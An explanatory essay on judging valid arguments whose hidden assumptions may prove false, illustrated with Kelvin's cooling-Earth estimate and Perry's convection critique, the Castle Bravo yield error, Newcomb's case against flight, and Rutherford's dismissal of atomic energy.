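# How to assess arguments whose background assumptions may later prove false

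## Valid arguments and the assumptions behind them

An argument can be valid and still reach a false conclusion because its author assumed something false. Often the false assumption is one person's oversight. Sometimes nearly every competent person of the period shares it, as with Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century calculation of the age of the Earth, and then a critic can check every step and find nothing wrong. Logicians, philosophers of science and strategic planners have all studied how such failures happen and what a careful reasoner can do about them. The problem matters in current disputes about artificial intelligence, where people on every side draw large conclusions from long arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

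### Validity and soundness

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example of an argument that every toaster is a time-travel device because every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold is a time-travel device. Both premises are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if they were true. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises, stated and unstated, are all true, so its conclusion is also true.

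In *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* (2018), the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the idea to single steps. If x = y, then 2x = 2y always follows. But xy = xz does not imply that y = z. If x = 0, y = 4 and z = 17, the first equation is true (0 = 0) and the second is false (4 = 17). A reader can approve or reject such a step without having a view on the whole argument's conclusion.

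Suppose a traveller reasons that the last train home leaves at 11:40 on weekdays, and today is a weekday, so the last train home leaves at 11:40 tonight. The argument is valid, but the traveller got the time from a poster on the platform, and the railway had changed its timetable on Sunday. The last train left at 11:10. Rechecking the steps would not have revealed the mistake, because it came from assuming that the poster was up to date. The traveller never stated that assumption and probably never consciously thought it.

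Finding the fault does not show that the conclusion is false. The railway might have put on an extra train at 11:40 that night for a football crowd, in which case the traveller would have got home even though the argument was bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that unsound arguments can have true conclusions, so exposing a false premise only removes one reason for believing the conclusion.

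Most arguments about the world are not strictly deductive. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* contrasts deductive arguments with inductive ones, whose premises give only some grounds for the conclusion. For example, the 11:40 has run on each of the last two hundred weekdays, so it will probably run tonight. Inductive arguments can fail in the same way, because two hundred past departures are good evidence about tonight only if nothing relevant has changed since the last one.

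### Background assumptions and frameworks

A background assumption is something that an argument needs to be true but that its author takes for granted, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Unstated Premises* (Burke, 1985) gives an example that shows two roles such an assumption can play. Someone says that a glass of wine can't be Port, because if it were, it would be sweet. The conclusion follows only if we add the unstated premise that this wine is not sweet. Burke calls this kind of assumption a "gap-filler", a term he borrows from the philosopher Robert Ennis. The speaker also has some reason for the stated premise that Port is sweet, and Ennis calls an assumption that serves as such a reason "back-up". The textbook chapter *The Problem of Missing Premises* warns against treating every unstated assumption as a missing premise, since many fill no gap in the inference.

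Checking an argument's logic will reveal a missing gap-filler, because the argument is invalid without it, but it won't reveal a false back-up, which doesn't affect validity. The traveller's trust in the poster was a back-up, so even a perfect logician could have read the argument and found no error in it.

Any argument of some length has many background assumptions, most of which need no attention. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army, counted an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's plans. Dewar's 2002 book on the method, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, renamed such assumptions "load-bearing". The term also suits arguments, where a load-bearing assumption is one whose falsehood would change the conclusion and not just its details. Dewar's running example is a romantic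 dinner whose planner thinks about the table and the weather but takes it for granted that the guest will love the restaurant's seafood menu, when the guest may be allergic to seafood or hate it. Dewar estimates that a significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them unstated, and that most of those either bear no load or are in no danger of failing. The assumption that the sun will rise tomorrow, for example, is load-bearing but safe to ignore. Planners get hurt by the few unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and likely to fail. Some of these were once explicit. Dewar describes organisations that wrote down the assumptions behind a successful plan, then forgot them as the plan became routine, until nobody inside could challenge them.

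A false assumption can also be harmless. Economists have argued about this for decades because their models contain assumptions that nobody believes, and Milton Friedman even claimed that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had confused three kinds of assumption. A theorist may assume that some factor has a negligible effect on the outcome, specify the domain in which the theory applies, or simplify temporarily to develop the theory in stages. For example, a physicist might leave out air resistance when calculating how long a stone takes to fall from a roof. It is false that there is no air, but the calculation requires only that the air make too little difference to matter, which is true. For a feather, the same omission would make the answer badly wrong. So nobody can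 tell whether an argument depends on an assumption without knowing which question the argument is supposed to answer.

Other assumptions are hard to list because they belong to the framework, the set of concepts, theories and accepted methods people use to pose and answer a question. The traveller may be unsure whether the walk to the station takes fifteen minutes or twenty. This is parameter uncertainty, doubt about the numbers in a model whose structure the traveller takes as given, and the traveller can allow for it by leaving early. Leaving early doesn't help if the drivers have gone on strike and no trains are running. Doubt about whether trains are running to a timetable tonight is framework uncertainty, and estimating the walk more carefully does not reduce it.

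### What a failed prediction shows

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that experience can show that some assumption is false without showing which one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a single hypothesis has no observable consequences until a scientist combines it with others about the surroundings, what else might interfere, and how the measuring instruments work. A failed prediction therefore shows only that at least one of the combined hypotheses is false.

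Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, writes this out for Newton's account of the solar system. Newton's theory consists of three laws of motion and the law of gravity; call the four together T. Nobody can work out from T alone where a planet will appear. An astronomer has to add auxiliary hypotheses, A, for instance that only gravitational forces act on the planets and that the Sun is very much heavier than any of them. The logic of a failed prediction then runs:

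- If T and A are both true, astronomers will observe O.
- Astronomers do not observe O.
- Therefore T and A are not both true.

Logic cannot settle which premise to give up, and nineteenth-century astronomers twice had to decide for themselves. Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position. Mercury seemed to pose the same problem, since the point of its orbit closest to the Sun advanced slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier again proposed a hidden planet, Vulcan, but nobody could find it. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the unexplained advance at 41.24 seconds of arc per century, plus or minus 2.09, which is less than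 an eightieth of a degree. Einstein's general theory of relativity, proposed in 1915 to replace Newton's, gives 42.89.

Newcomb's margin of 2.09 expresses parameter uncertainty well, since Einstein's figure falls within it. But no such margin could cover the possibility that the false assumption was Newton's theory of gravity. Because the discrepancy was tiny, an astronomer in 1898 could reasonably have blamed an auxiliary hypothesis instead, as Gillies agrees.

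In a more recent case from physics, by contrast, the established theory survived and an assumption about the equipment was probably false. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos seemed to travel about 20 parts per million faster than light over the roughly 720 kilometres from CERN in Switzerland to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. Either relativity or the measurement was wrong. In an update to its announcement, CERN (2011) described two possible faults in the timing equipment. One, in an oscillator, would have made the flight time look too long, so correcting it would make the anomaly bigger. The other, in an optical fibre connector, would have made the flight time look too short and so could have produced the anomaly. Later measurements found no neutrinos faster than light, and New Electronics' *Neutrinos do not exceed speed of light, latest experiment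 shows* reported a faulty part of the fibre-optic timing system as a likely cause.

Philosophers disagree about how far Duhem's thesis reaches. Duhem confined it to physics. Gillies thinks it is too sweeping even there, because enough observations of a planet off its ellipse would refute Kepler's law of elliptical orbits, with little help from other hypotheses. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the thesis to all knowledge, including logic and mathematics. Assessing arguments requires only the modest version, which is that important claims are tested in groups and people tend to protect some of the claims in a group. Duhem himself noted that there are always some theoretical elements which the physicists of an epoch "agree in accepting without test". His example was that light travels in straight lines, which people believed for thousands of years until physicists had to modify it to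 explain diffraction.

Duhem thought that when logic does not settle the choice, the "good sense" of scientists guides it. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the theory that light consists of particles by adjusting one auxiliary assumption after another, but he gave it up once Léon Foucault had shown that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Logic did not oblige him to, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have been unreasonable. Good sense is a weak safeguard, though, as Duhem's own case shows. He had written that even Newton's law of gravity was provisional, yet in a 1915 booklet he dismissed relativity, the theory with which Einstein replaced it, as an aberration of the German mind. Gillies partly excuses the booklet as wartime polemic, but Duhem did reject the theory.

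### Accepting a conclusion or rejecting a premise

The same choice comes up without any experiment whenever a valid argument has a conclusion that is hard to believe. One person accepts the conclusion because the premises seemed true, while another is sure the conclusion is false and infers that a premise must be false too. Logicians call these patterns modus ponens (if A then B; A; so B) and modus tollens (if A then B; not B; so not A). The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects dozens of disputes in which the parties agree about the logic but disagree about whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise.

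Two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, which the essay quotes, show that the form of an argument helps little in deciding whether to reject its assumption. If we suppose that x² = 2 has a solution that is a ratio of whole numbers, a few valid steps lead to a whole number that is both even and odd, and mathematicians reject the supposition. If we suppose that x² = −1 has a solution, a few valid steps lead to a number that is neither positive nor negative nor zero. Mathematicians accept this result, and imaginary numbers have been useful ever since.

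Rejecting a premise is often right. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by saying, in effect, that he was surer of having a hand than of any premise in their arguments. But rejecting a premise can also go badly wrong. In the 1930s Einstein derived from quantum mechanics a consequence that he mocked as "spooky action at a distance" and counted against the theory. Experiments decades later confirmed the consequence. A person willing to reject any premise to keep a favourite belief can also never lose an argument, which is why the essay warns that rejecting premises can become a licence for fanaticism.

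A reasonable reader compares two degrees of confidence: how sure they are that the premises, including the unstated ones, are all true, and how sure they are, on separate grounds, that the conclusion is false. A reader who rejects the conclusion still has to find out where the argument fails. Gary Drescher, in a passage the essay quotes, distinguishes countering an argument, which means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, from invalidating it, which means finding the step or premise that fails. If an argument has only been countered, two arguments contradict each other and nobody has explained what is wrong with either.

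### How rare are good arguments for false conclusions?

Yudkowsky grants that there are "genuinely good arguments for false conclusions", such as Kelvin's, but says they are "of course" much rarer than bad arguments for true ones. He also says that good arguments usually don't lead to false conclusions. If he is right, a person who has checked an argument carefully can mostly trust it. Otherwise, a valid argument from premises that everyone accepts is a much weaker guide than it seems.

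In Bayesian terms, which treat belief as a matter of probability, strong evidence for a claim is almost by definition evidence that would very rarely turn up if the claim were false. But false conclusions can still be common among well-supported ones. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 hypotheses, only one of which is true, and a certain kind of evidence turns up for every true hypothesis and for 1 in 100 false ones. This evidence is strong, but it will turn up for about ten false hypotheses as well as the true one. The outcome depends on the base rate, which is the share of hypotheses in the whole group that are true.

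People also judge how strong the evidence is with their background assumptions already in place. Several lines of argument that agree can fail together if they all depend on one shared assumption, even though they look like independent confirmation. Yudkowsky himself describes Kelvin's case this way. So "much rarer" is an empirical claim, and testing it would require finding what share of the arguments that competent people judged good at the time had false conclusions. Yudkowsky doesn't give that figure, and his definition of strong evidence can't replace it.

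Assessing an argument involves three separate questions: whether it is valid, whether its assumptions are true, and how much anyone should believe its conclusion given doubt about those assumptions. A competent logician can usually settle validity by checking the steps. Whether the assumptions are true is a question about the world, and a person can get it wrong without making a logical error.

The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as all its premises taken together. Someone who gives each of seven independent premises a 90 percent chance should therefore give the conclusion at least about a 48 percent chance. The conclusion may be more probable than that, since it could be true for some other reason. But if the argument needs an eighth premise that nobody has noticed, leaving it out amounts to treating it as certain, and the conclusion's probability could be below 48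 percent.

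## Kelvin's age of the Earth, a correct calculation from a false assumption

Geologists now put the age of the Earth at about 4.5 billion years. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Earth had been solid for about 98 million years, and he later lowered the figure to little more than 20 million. His arithmetic was correct and his measurements were reasonable, so the mistake must lie in one of his assumptions, though people still disagree about which one.

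Kelvin attacked a real weakness in the geology of his day. Many leading British geologists held that the processes shaping the Earth had always acted at about their present strength, and set no limit on the time available. In 1867 Kelvin asked one of them, Andrew Ramsay, whether geological history could have run for 10 billion years, and Ramsay said yes. Kelvin objected that a hot body with no new supply of heat must cool, so the heat still coming out of the Earth ought to limit how old it could be.

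### Dating a body by how far it has cooled

*Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007), by the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter, explains the method with a roast turkey moved straight from a hot oven to a freezer 200 degrees colder. After 5 minutes, only the outer centimetre has cooled, so the temperature rises by 20 degrees per millimetre inwards from the skin. After 20 minutes, the outer two centimetres have cooled and the rise is 10 degrees per millimetre. Cooling takes four times as long to reach twice as deep, so someone who later measures a rise of 5 degrees per millimetre can work out that the turkey has been in the freezer for 80 minutes.

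Kelvin treated the Earth in the same way. Temperature rises with depth wherever people have dug or drilled far enough, and the French mathematician Joseph Fourier had worked out how heat spreads through a solid. Suppose a very large solid starts at one temperature throughout, and its surface suddenly becomes cold and stays cold. After a time t, the temperature gradient near the surface is

G = T / √(πκt)

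Here T is the difference between the starting temperature and the surface temperature, and κ is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast a change of temperature spreads through the material. Solving for the time gives

t = T² / (πκG²)

Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, used these values:

- T was 7,000°F (about 3,900°C), the usual estimate for the melting point of rock.
- G was 1°F for every 50 feet of depth (about 36°C per kilometre), a rough average of measurements from different places.
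- κ was 400 square feet per year (about 1.18 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second), from underground temperatures at three sites near Edinburgh.

In metric units, T/G is about 108,000 metres. Squaring that and dividing by πκ gives about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 100 million years. The same calculation in Kelvin's own units gives his figure of 98 million years.

Kelvin knew that his inputs were rough. Because the formula squares the melting point, raising it to 10,000°F doubles the age to 200 million years. Measured temperature gradients ranged from 1/110 to 1/15 of a degree Fahrenheit per foot, and he wrote that "we are very ignorant" of how heat changes the properties of rock. So he gave limits of 20 million and 400 million years.

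Those limits allowed fairly for uncertainty in the parameters, but the true age is more than ten times the upper limit. To get 4.5 billion years from the formula, Kelvin would have needed a starting temperature of about 26,000°C, or a temperature gradient of about 5°C per kilometre, when the lowest he quoted was about 17°C per kilometre. Better measurements would not have helped. England and colleagues report that the best modern values for all three quantities give an age between 24 million and 96 million years.

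### The assumptions

England and colleagues identify three assumptions that Kelvin added to the principle that energy is conserved. He assumed that the Earth is rigid, that its physical properties are uniform, and that no undiscovered source of energy heats it.

Kelvin's paper defends two of these assumptions, so not all of them were oversights. He considered whether slow chemical reactions might be producing the heat and judged this "extremely improbable", though not impossible. He preferred, "in the present state of science", to treat the Earth as a chemically inert body that was simply cooling.

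Kelvin argued that the Earth had become solid all the way through, or nearly so, before its surface cooled. Experiments had shown that molten granite, slate and trachyte shrink by about a fifth when they freeze. A crust forming on an ocean of lava would therefore be denser than the liquid under it, so it would crack and sink, and solid rock would build up from the bottom. He had also concluded that the Earth as a whole is more rigid than a globe of glass, and probably than one of steel, and studies of the tides supported this conclusion.

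This was good evidence that the Earth is mostly solid. But Kelvin's formula holds only if heat moved through the interior by conduction alone throughout the Earth's history. To infer that from the Earth's solidity, he had to assume that rock which resists the pull of the tides for a few hours will not flow over millions of years. That assumption was false, because the mantle, the 2,900 kilometres of rock between the crust and the core, creeps like a very thick liquid. Hot rock rises and cold rock sinks, and this circulation, called convection, carries far more heat than conduction can.

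### Perry's solid lid

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the flaw in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin in private, failed, and published in *Nature* in 1895. Perry wrote that it was hopeless to expect Kelvin to have made an error in calculation, so he examined the assumptions.

In Kelvin's model the cooled outer layer keeps thickening, so heat from below has further to travel and the temperature gradient near the surface keeps falling. After much more than 100 million years, the gradient would be lower than the one measured in mines. Perry pointed out that the layer would stop thickening if heat moved more easily in the deep interior than near the surface. He imagined a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a fluid that convection keeps well mixed. England and colleagues report that this model fits the measured gradients for any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

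We can check this roughly with Kelvin's numbers. At the start, the whole 3,900°C difference lies across the 50-kilometre lid, so the gradient is 78°C per kilometre. The interior then cools as a single body. If the lid and the interior hold heat equally well, the temperature difference shrinks exponentially with a time constant of RL/(3κ), where R is the Earth's radius and L is the thickness of the lid. The time constant is about 2.9 billion years, so the gradient takes about 2.2 billion years to fall from 78 to the observed 36°C per kilometre. This age is more than twenty times Kelvin's, with the same values of T, G and κ.

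More efficient heat transport inside the planet implies an older Earth, even though a convecting Earth loses heat faster than a conducting one of the same age. Kelvin started from the heat that escapes today and asked how long the supply could have lasted. In his model, only about the outermost 100 kilometres had contributed any heat, whereas in Perry's the whole interior had, so the supply could have lasted longer.

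Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, points out that Kelvin could have got a roughly correct age just by dividing the Earth's total heat by the rate at which it loses heat. With current figures, the answer is about 10 billion years. Kelvin had done a similar calculation in *The "Doctrine of Uniformity" in Geology Briefly Refuted* (Thomson, 1865), where he worked out how much heat the Earth would have lost in 20 billion years at its present rate. He was arguing, correctly, against geologists who assumed millions of millions of years.

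### Kelvin's reply

Perry had suggested several ways in which heat might move more easily at depth, including convection and the possibility that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock. Kelvin's reply, which appears in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, was almost entirely about the second. Perry had supposed that conductivity rises by 75 percent for every 100°C. Kelvin presented the physicist Robert Weber's measurements on five rocks, in which conductivity hardly changed with temperature for basalt and marble and fell for the other three. He also showed that Perry's first calculation exaggerated the effect. By then Perry had published a more general solution, in *On the Age of the Earth*, that cut one of his results by more than two-thirds.

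Kelvin was right on both points, but neither was relevant to whether the interior flows. Perry had tried to raise this possibility with him by mentioning cobbler's wax. Kelvin liked to show visitors a jar in which a layer of this wax lay on floating corks, with bullets resting on top. Over a year, too slowly to notice from day to day, the bullets sank to the bottom and the corks rose to the top. He used the jar to illustrate the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Perry granted that rock is not like wax, but argued that "10⁹ years is a long time, and the forces are great!"

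Kelvin used the same reply to lower his own estimate. New experiments had found that a typical basalt melts at under 1,200°C, far below the 3,900°C he had used in 1862. The American geologist Clarence King had used the new data, with an allowance for the effect of pressure on melting, to calculate an age of 24 million years, and Kelvin now said he did not differ much from King. His new estimate was about four times worse despite the more accurate melting temperature, because better data could not correct the wrong structure of his model.

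Kelvin seemed to have won the exchange. *On the Age of the World*, a geological article of the same year, called it "almost certain" that the evidence did not support Perry's idea about conductivity, and concluded that geologists would have even less time than they had supposed. Perry's result reached New Zealand by July 1895, when *Geological Time*, an article in the Tuapeka Times, reported that the Earth might be enormously older than earlier calculations allowed. But the article attributed this to higher conductivity and heat capacity in the interior, the version of the argument that Kelvin had already attacked.

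England and colleagues suggest other reasons why Perry's argument was neglected. Perry revered Kelvin and soon went back to other work. Biologists welcomed Perry's conclusion but admitted they could not follow his argument. Many geologists took the argument as proof that simple physics did not apply to the real Earth, although Perry had used physics just as simple as Kelvin's.

### Why radioactivity gets the blame

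In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radioactive decay gives off heat. The next year the physicist Ernest Rutherford lectured on the subject at the Royal Institution in London and saw Kelvin in the audience. By Rutherford's account, Kelvin fell asleep but woke and glared at him when the lecture turned to the age of the Earth. Kelvin beamed when Rutherford quickly said that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age provided that nobody discovered a new source of heat, and that this prophetic remark referred to radium.

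Rutherford told the story often, and England and colleagues think its charm helped to spread a mistaken explanation. Radioactivity, which Kelvin knew nothing about, supplies about half of the heat that now escapes from the Earth. But adding it to his calculation barely changes the age it gives. Radioactive heat arises throughout the mantle, and in 100 million years conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the outermost 100 kilometres, about 5 percent of the mantle's volume. England and colleagues report that a more careful calculation, using the actual distribution of radioactive heating, gives the same result.

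Changing one thing at a time shows which assumption was load-bearing:

| Change to Kelvin's 1862 calculation | Age of the Earth |
|---|---|
| None | 98 million years |
| Modern values for T, G and κ | 24 to 96 million years |
| Radioactive heat added, interior still conducting | Almost unchanged |
| 50 km solid lid over a convecting interior | Up to 2 or 3 billion years |

Radioactivity does matter once the interior can flow, because convection can then bring up heat from the whole mantle. A full account of the Earth's cooling needs both radioactivity and convection. But Stevenson agrees that Kelvin's main error was to allow only conduction, and says that the Earth would very probably convect even without radioactive heat.

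Careful writers have nevertheless repeated the story that Kelvin's estimate failed because he did not know about radioactivity. In *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* (1975), a book on the history of the dispute, Burchfield wrote that the discovery of radioactivity "destroyed the basis for Kelvin's calculations". *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about hidden flaws in scientific risk estimates, cites Burchfield and gives the unknown heat source as the reason for the error. Yudkowsky's essay on local validity attributes the failure of all Kelvin's arguments to his ignorance of nuclear reactions.

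Mistaking the cause of Kelvin's error leads to the wrong lesson. Ord and colleagues distinguish a failure of theory, where the general science is inadequate, from a failure of the model built with it. They class Kelvin's error as a theory failure because nobody in his day knew about radioactive decay. If his error was neglecting convection, it was mostly a model failure. Physicists already understood convection, and Kelvin had discussed it in the molten early Earth in the same 1862 paper, so a contemporary could find the mistake, as Perry did.

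Some researchers dispute the new diagnosis. England, Molnar and Richter first set it out in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007). Hofmeister and Criss (2007) published a critical comment in the same journal, and England and colleagues replied. *Religious assumptions in Lord Kelvin's estimates of the Earth's age* (2011) argues instead that Kelvin mainly wanted to destroy Darwin's theory of evolution and that religion shaped his physics. It also says he contradicted himself by using mathematics that applies only to solids when he believed the Earth had begun as a hot liquid, and that he never admitted this. But Kelvin raised that very objection in 1862 and answered it by arguing that the Earth had solidified before its surface cooled. His motives may explain why he held on to the estimate for so long, but they don't show which assumption made it wrong. The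 2011 article is close to Stevenson on the physics, since it also says that counting all the Earth's internal heat would have given a much greater age.

### The Sun and the false comfort of agreement

Kelvin also estimated the age of the Sun. Under the physics of the time, gravity was the only plausible source of the Sun's energy. Matter falling together to form the Sun would have released heat, and Kelvin calculated that this heat could have kept the Sun shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. The Sun's energy actually comes from nuclear fusion, which joins hydrogen nuclei into helium.

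The usual story is correct for Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age. He could not have corrected the calculation with the physics he knew, and MacTutor's *Kelvin on the sun* comments that nobody could have produced a correct theory before the atom's structure was discovered. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Yudkowsky uses the estimate as a rare example of an error that a smarter scientist might not have foreseen. That reading is reasonable, but Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age would be a bad example.

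The estimated ages of the Earth and the Sun seemed to confirm each other. In 1893 King compared his figure of 24 million years for the Earth with estimates of 15 or 20 million for the Sun. He wrote that the agreement "throws the burden of proof upon those who hold to the vaguely vast age" that geologists inferred from layers of sediment. Kelvin quoted the passage with approval at the end of his reply to Perry.

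Kelvin's age estimates for the Earth and the Sun agreed by coincidence. He underestimated the Earth's age because he ignored convection, and the Sun's because he did not know about fusion. Stevenson calls it Kelvin's "misfortune" that the answers came out alike. The match was also less impressive than it looked, because Kelvin's original range for the Earth was 20 to 400 million years and his figure for the Sun was an upper limit, so the two could easily overlap without either being right.

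Kelvin's third argument did share its weak point with the first. The tides slow the Earth's rotation, and a planet that spins faster bulges more at the equator. Kelvin reasoned that if the Earth had solidified very long ago, it would have kept a larger bulge than it has now. This works only if solid rock holds its shape indefinitely. Scientific American's *Note on Sir William Thomson's Arguments for the Age of the Earth*, published before Thomson became Lord Kelvin, replied that if the Earth can change shape, the bulge would have shrunk as the rotation slowed. So at least one critic had questioned the Earth's rigidity years before Perry did, though in response to a different argument.

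### Warnings at the time

Other evidence that rock can flow also counted against an interior that could never move, though it didn't give an age for the Earth. Geologists had worked out that mountain ranges float on denser material below, as icebergs float on water, and widely understood that this required a fluid mantle. Perry reminded Kelvin that passages in mines slowly close up and that the Earth's layers wrinkle under long pressure.

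The geological record was the most important warning. In his 1902 textbook, the geologist Geikie put the time since the earliest life at probably not much less than 100 million years. That fitted easily within Kelvin's 1862 limits but was about four times the age he accepted in 1895. The conflict worsened as Kelvin's inputs improved, which should have suggested that the inputs were not the problem.

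Geologists were in a weak position to argue the point. Thomas Huxley, defending them in 1869, said most of them thought the Earth's cooling had made no practical difference during the period the rocks record. In *Geological Dynamics*, Kelvin asked what calculation supported this opinion, and Burchfield writes that Huxley had no substantive answer to Kelvin's physics. Geologists' own estimates of the Earth's age were also badly wrong, often more so than Kelvin's.

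Historians disagree about how firmly geologists resisted Kelvin's estimate. *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* describes their opposition as virtually unanimous, while Burchfield describes them as retreating, with Kelvin pushing them too far towards a short history. Kelvin thought they were coming round. In 1862 he complained that many leading geologists ignored or denied that the Earth was running down, but in a footnote added to *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* in 1889 he said that the opposite was now probably nearer the truth.

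A reader in 1895 could not have learned from the rocks that the mantle convects. The conflict between the geological evidence and Kelvin's calculation showed only that someone had made a false assumption. Kelvin was confident in his physics, so he looked for the mistake among the geologists, while Perry looked for it in the physics. By Perry's own account, friends interested in geology had sometimes asked him to criticise Kelvin's calculation, and for a long time he had told them it was hopeless to try.

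## How other arguments about technology failed, and some that held

Kelvin got the age of the Earth wrong because he left convection out of his model. Sixty years later, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb also left out a process, and discovered their mistake within seconds of the detonation. Other well-known arguments about technology failed because their authors treated the engineering of the day as a limit, overlooked another way of doing something, or assumed that a quantity would stay fixed.

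### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. It yielded 15 megatons, the equivalent of 15 million tons of TNT. Accounts of the predicted yield differ. Ord and colleagues give 4 to 8 megatons, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, gives 6 to 7, and the think tank Brookings gives 5 to 6. The actual yield was nearly double even the highest of these figures.

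The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, and nearly all the rest was lithium-7. A neutron that hits lithium-6 splits it into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily with heavy hydrogen and releases a great deal of energy. The designers counted on this reaction and treated the lithium-7 as almost inert. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, into helium, tritium and another neutron. A thermonuclear explosion produces plenty of fast neutrons, so the lithium-7 produced extra tritium fuel.

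Ord and colleagues class this as a model failure, since the designers understood the nuclear theory but applied it to too few reactions. They misleadingly call the missing process a decay, though lithium-7 is stable until something hits it. They also point out that the mistake happened in a hard science, in an experiment that everyone knew had high stakes.

Fallout from the test overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. Many accounts blame the unexpected yield, but Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) disagree in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They report that the designers had calculated an upper limit of 15 megatons before the test. The designers did not expect that yield but wanted safety planners to allow for it. The task force used the maximum yield to plan how to protect people and the most probable yield to plan how to protect equipment. William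 Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, set the distances for aircraft using a private upper limit above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the inhabited atolls would have received fallout even at the predicted yield, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud depend only weakly on yield. The cloud from a 7-megaton test later in the series rose to 94,000 feet and spread 45 miles across within ten minutes, not very different from Bravo's. If they are right, the assumption about lithium-7 explains why the predicted yield was wrong, but the belief that the islands were safe would have been wrong even if that assumption had been true. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the defence agency, so neither was disinterested, but the measurements of the smaller test support them.

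### Newcomb on flying machines

In essays of 1901 and 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that practical flying machines were out of reach. His main argument was that weight grows faster than wing area as a machine gets larger. If a builder doubles every dimension, the wings have four times the area but the machine weighs eight times as much, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. The flight of a bird or a small model is therefore poor evidence that a machine large enough for a person will fly. Newcomb thought success would require a new metal or a new force.

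The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can carry twice the weight per unit of wing area by flying 41 percent faster. If its shape is unchanged, it needs about eleven times the power for eight times the weight, so its engine must produce 41 percent more power per pound. Flight does get harder with size, and how much harder depends on how light engines can be. Newcomb had no good reason to think engines had reached their limit, and petrol engines were improving quickly.

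Wilbur and Orville Wright flew on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after the second essay appeared. Their machine was made of spruce, cotton cloth and steel wire, and had a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower. It used no new metal and no new force, so Newcomb's conclusion was false even for the materials of 1903. He had also asked how a pilot could stop, since a machine held up by its speed must fall when it slows down. Pilots solve this by touching down while still moving.

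The Wrights had checked the doubtful parts of the problem one at a time. Published tables of lift had misled them, so in 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured small wings of many shapes. They learned to control gliders before they added an engine.

*Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* cites the supposed impossibility of human flight as a famous case of scientists "just completely making up their pessimism". That is too harsh on Newcomb, who gave a real argument. He mistakenly treated the failures of existing machines as if they followed from the geometry.

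### Rutherford, Szilard and the second route

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He had good grounds. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the proton carried. But protons and nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged, so nearly every proton loses its energy in the target without splitting anything. If, as rough figures, each proton carries half a million electronvolts and one in a hundred million succeeds, the experimenter spends about 3 million times as much energy as the reactions release.

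Rutherford was right about beams of protons, but he wrongly assumed that an experimenter must supply the energy for every reaction separately. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and thought of another way. James Chadwick, also in Rutherford's laboratory, had discovered the neutron in 1932. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gives off two neutrons whenever it absorbs one, those two can cause two more reactions, which cause four, and so on. After 80 doublings, a single neutron has led to about 10²⁴ reactions, and the experimenter has supplied the energy only for the first.

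Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he did not know of an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and beryllium, an early candidate, does not. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not find evidence that neutrons split uranium until December 1938. Experiments in 1939 showed that each split releases more than one neutron on average, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction. So in 1933 Szilard had shown that Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy was premature, because it did not cover every route, but it was also too early to be confident that Szilard's own route would work.

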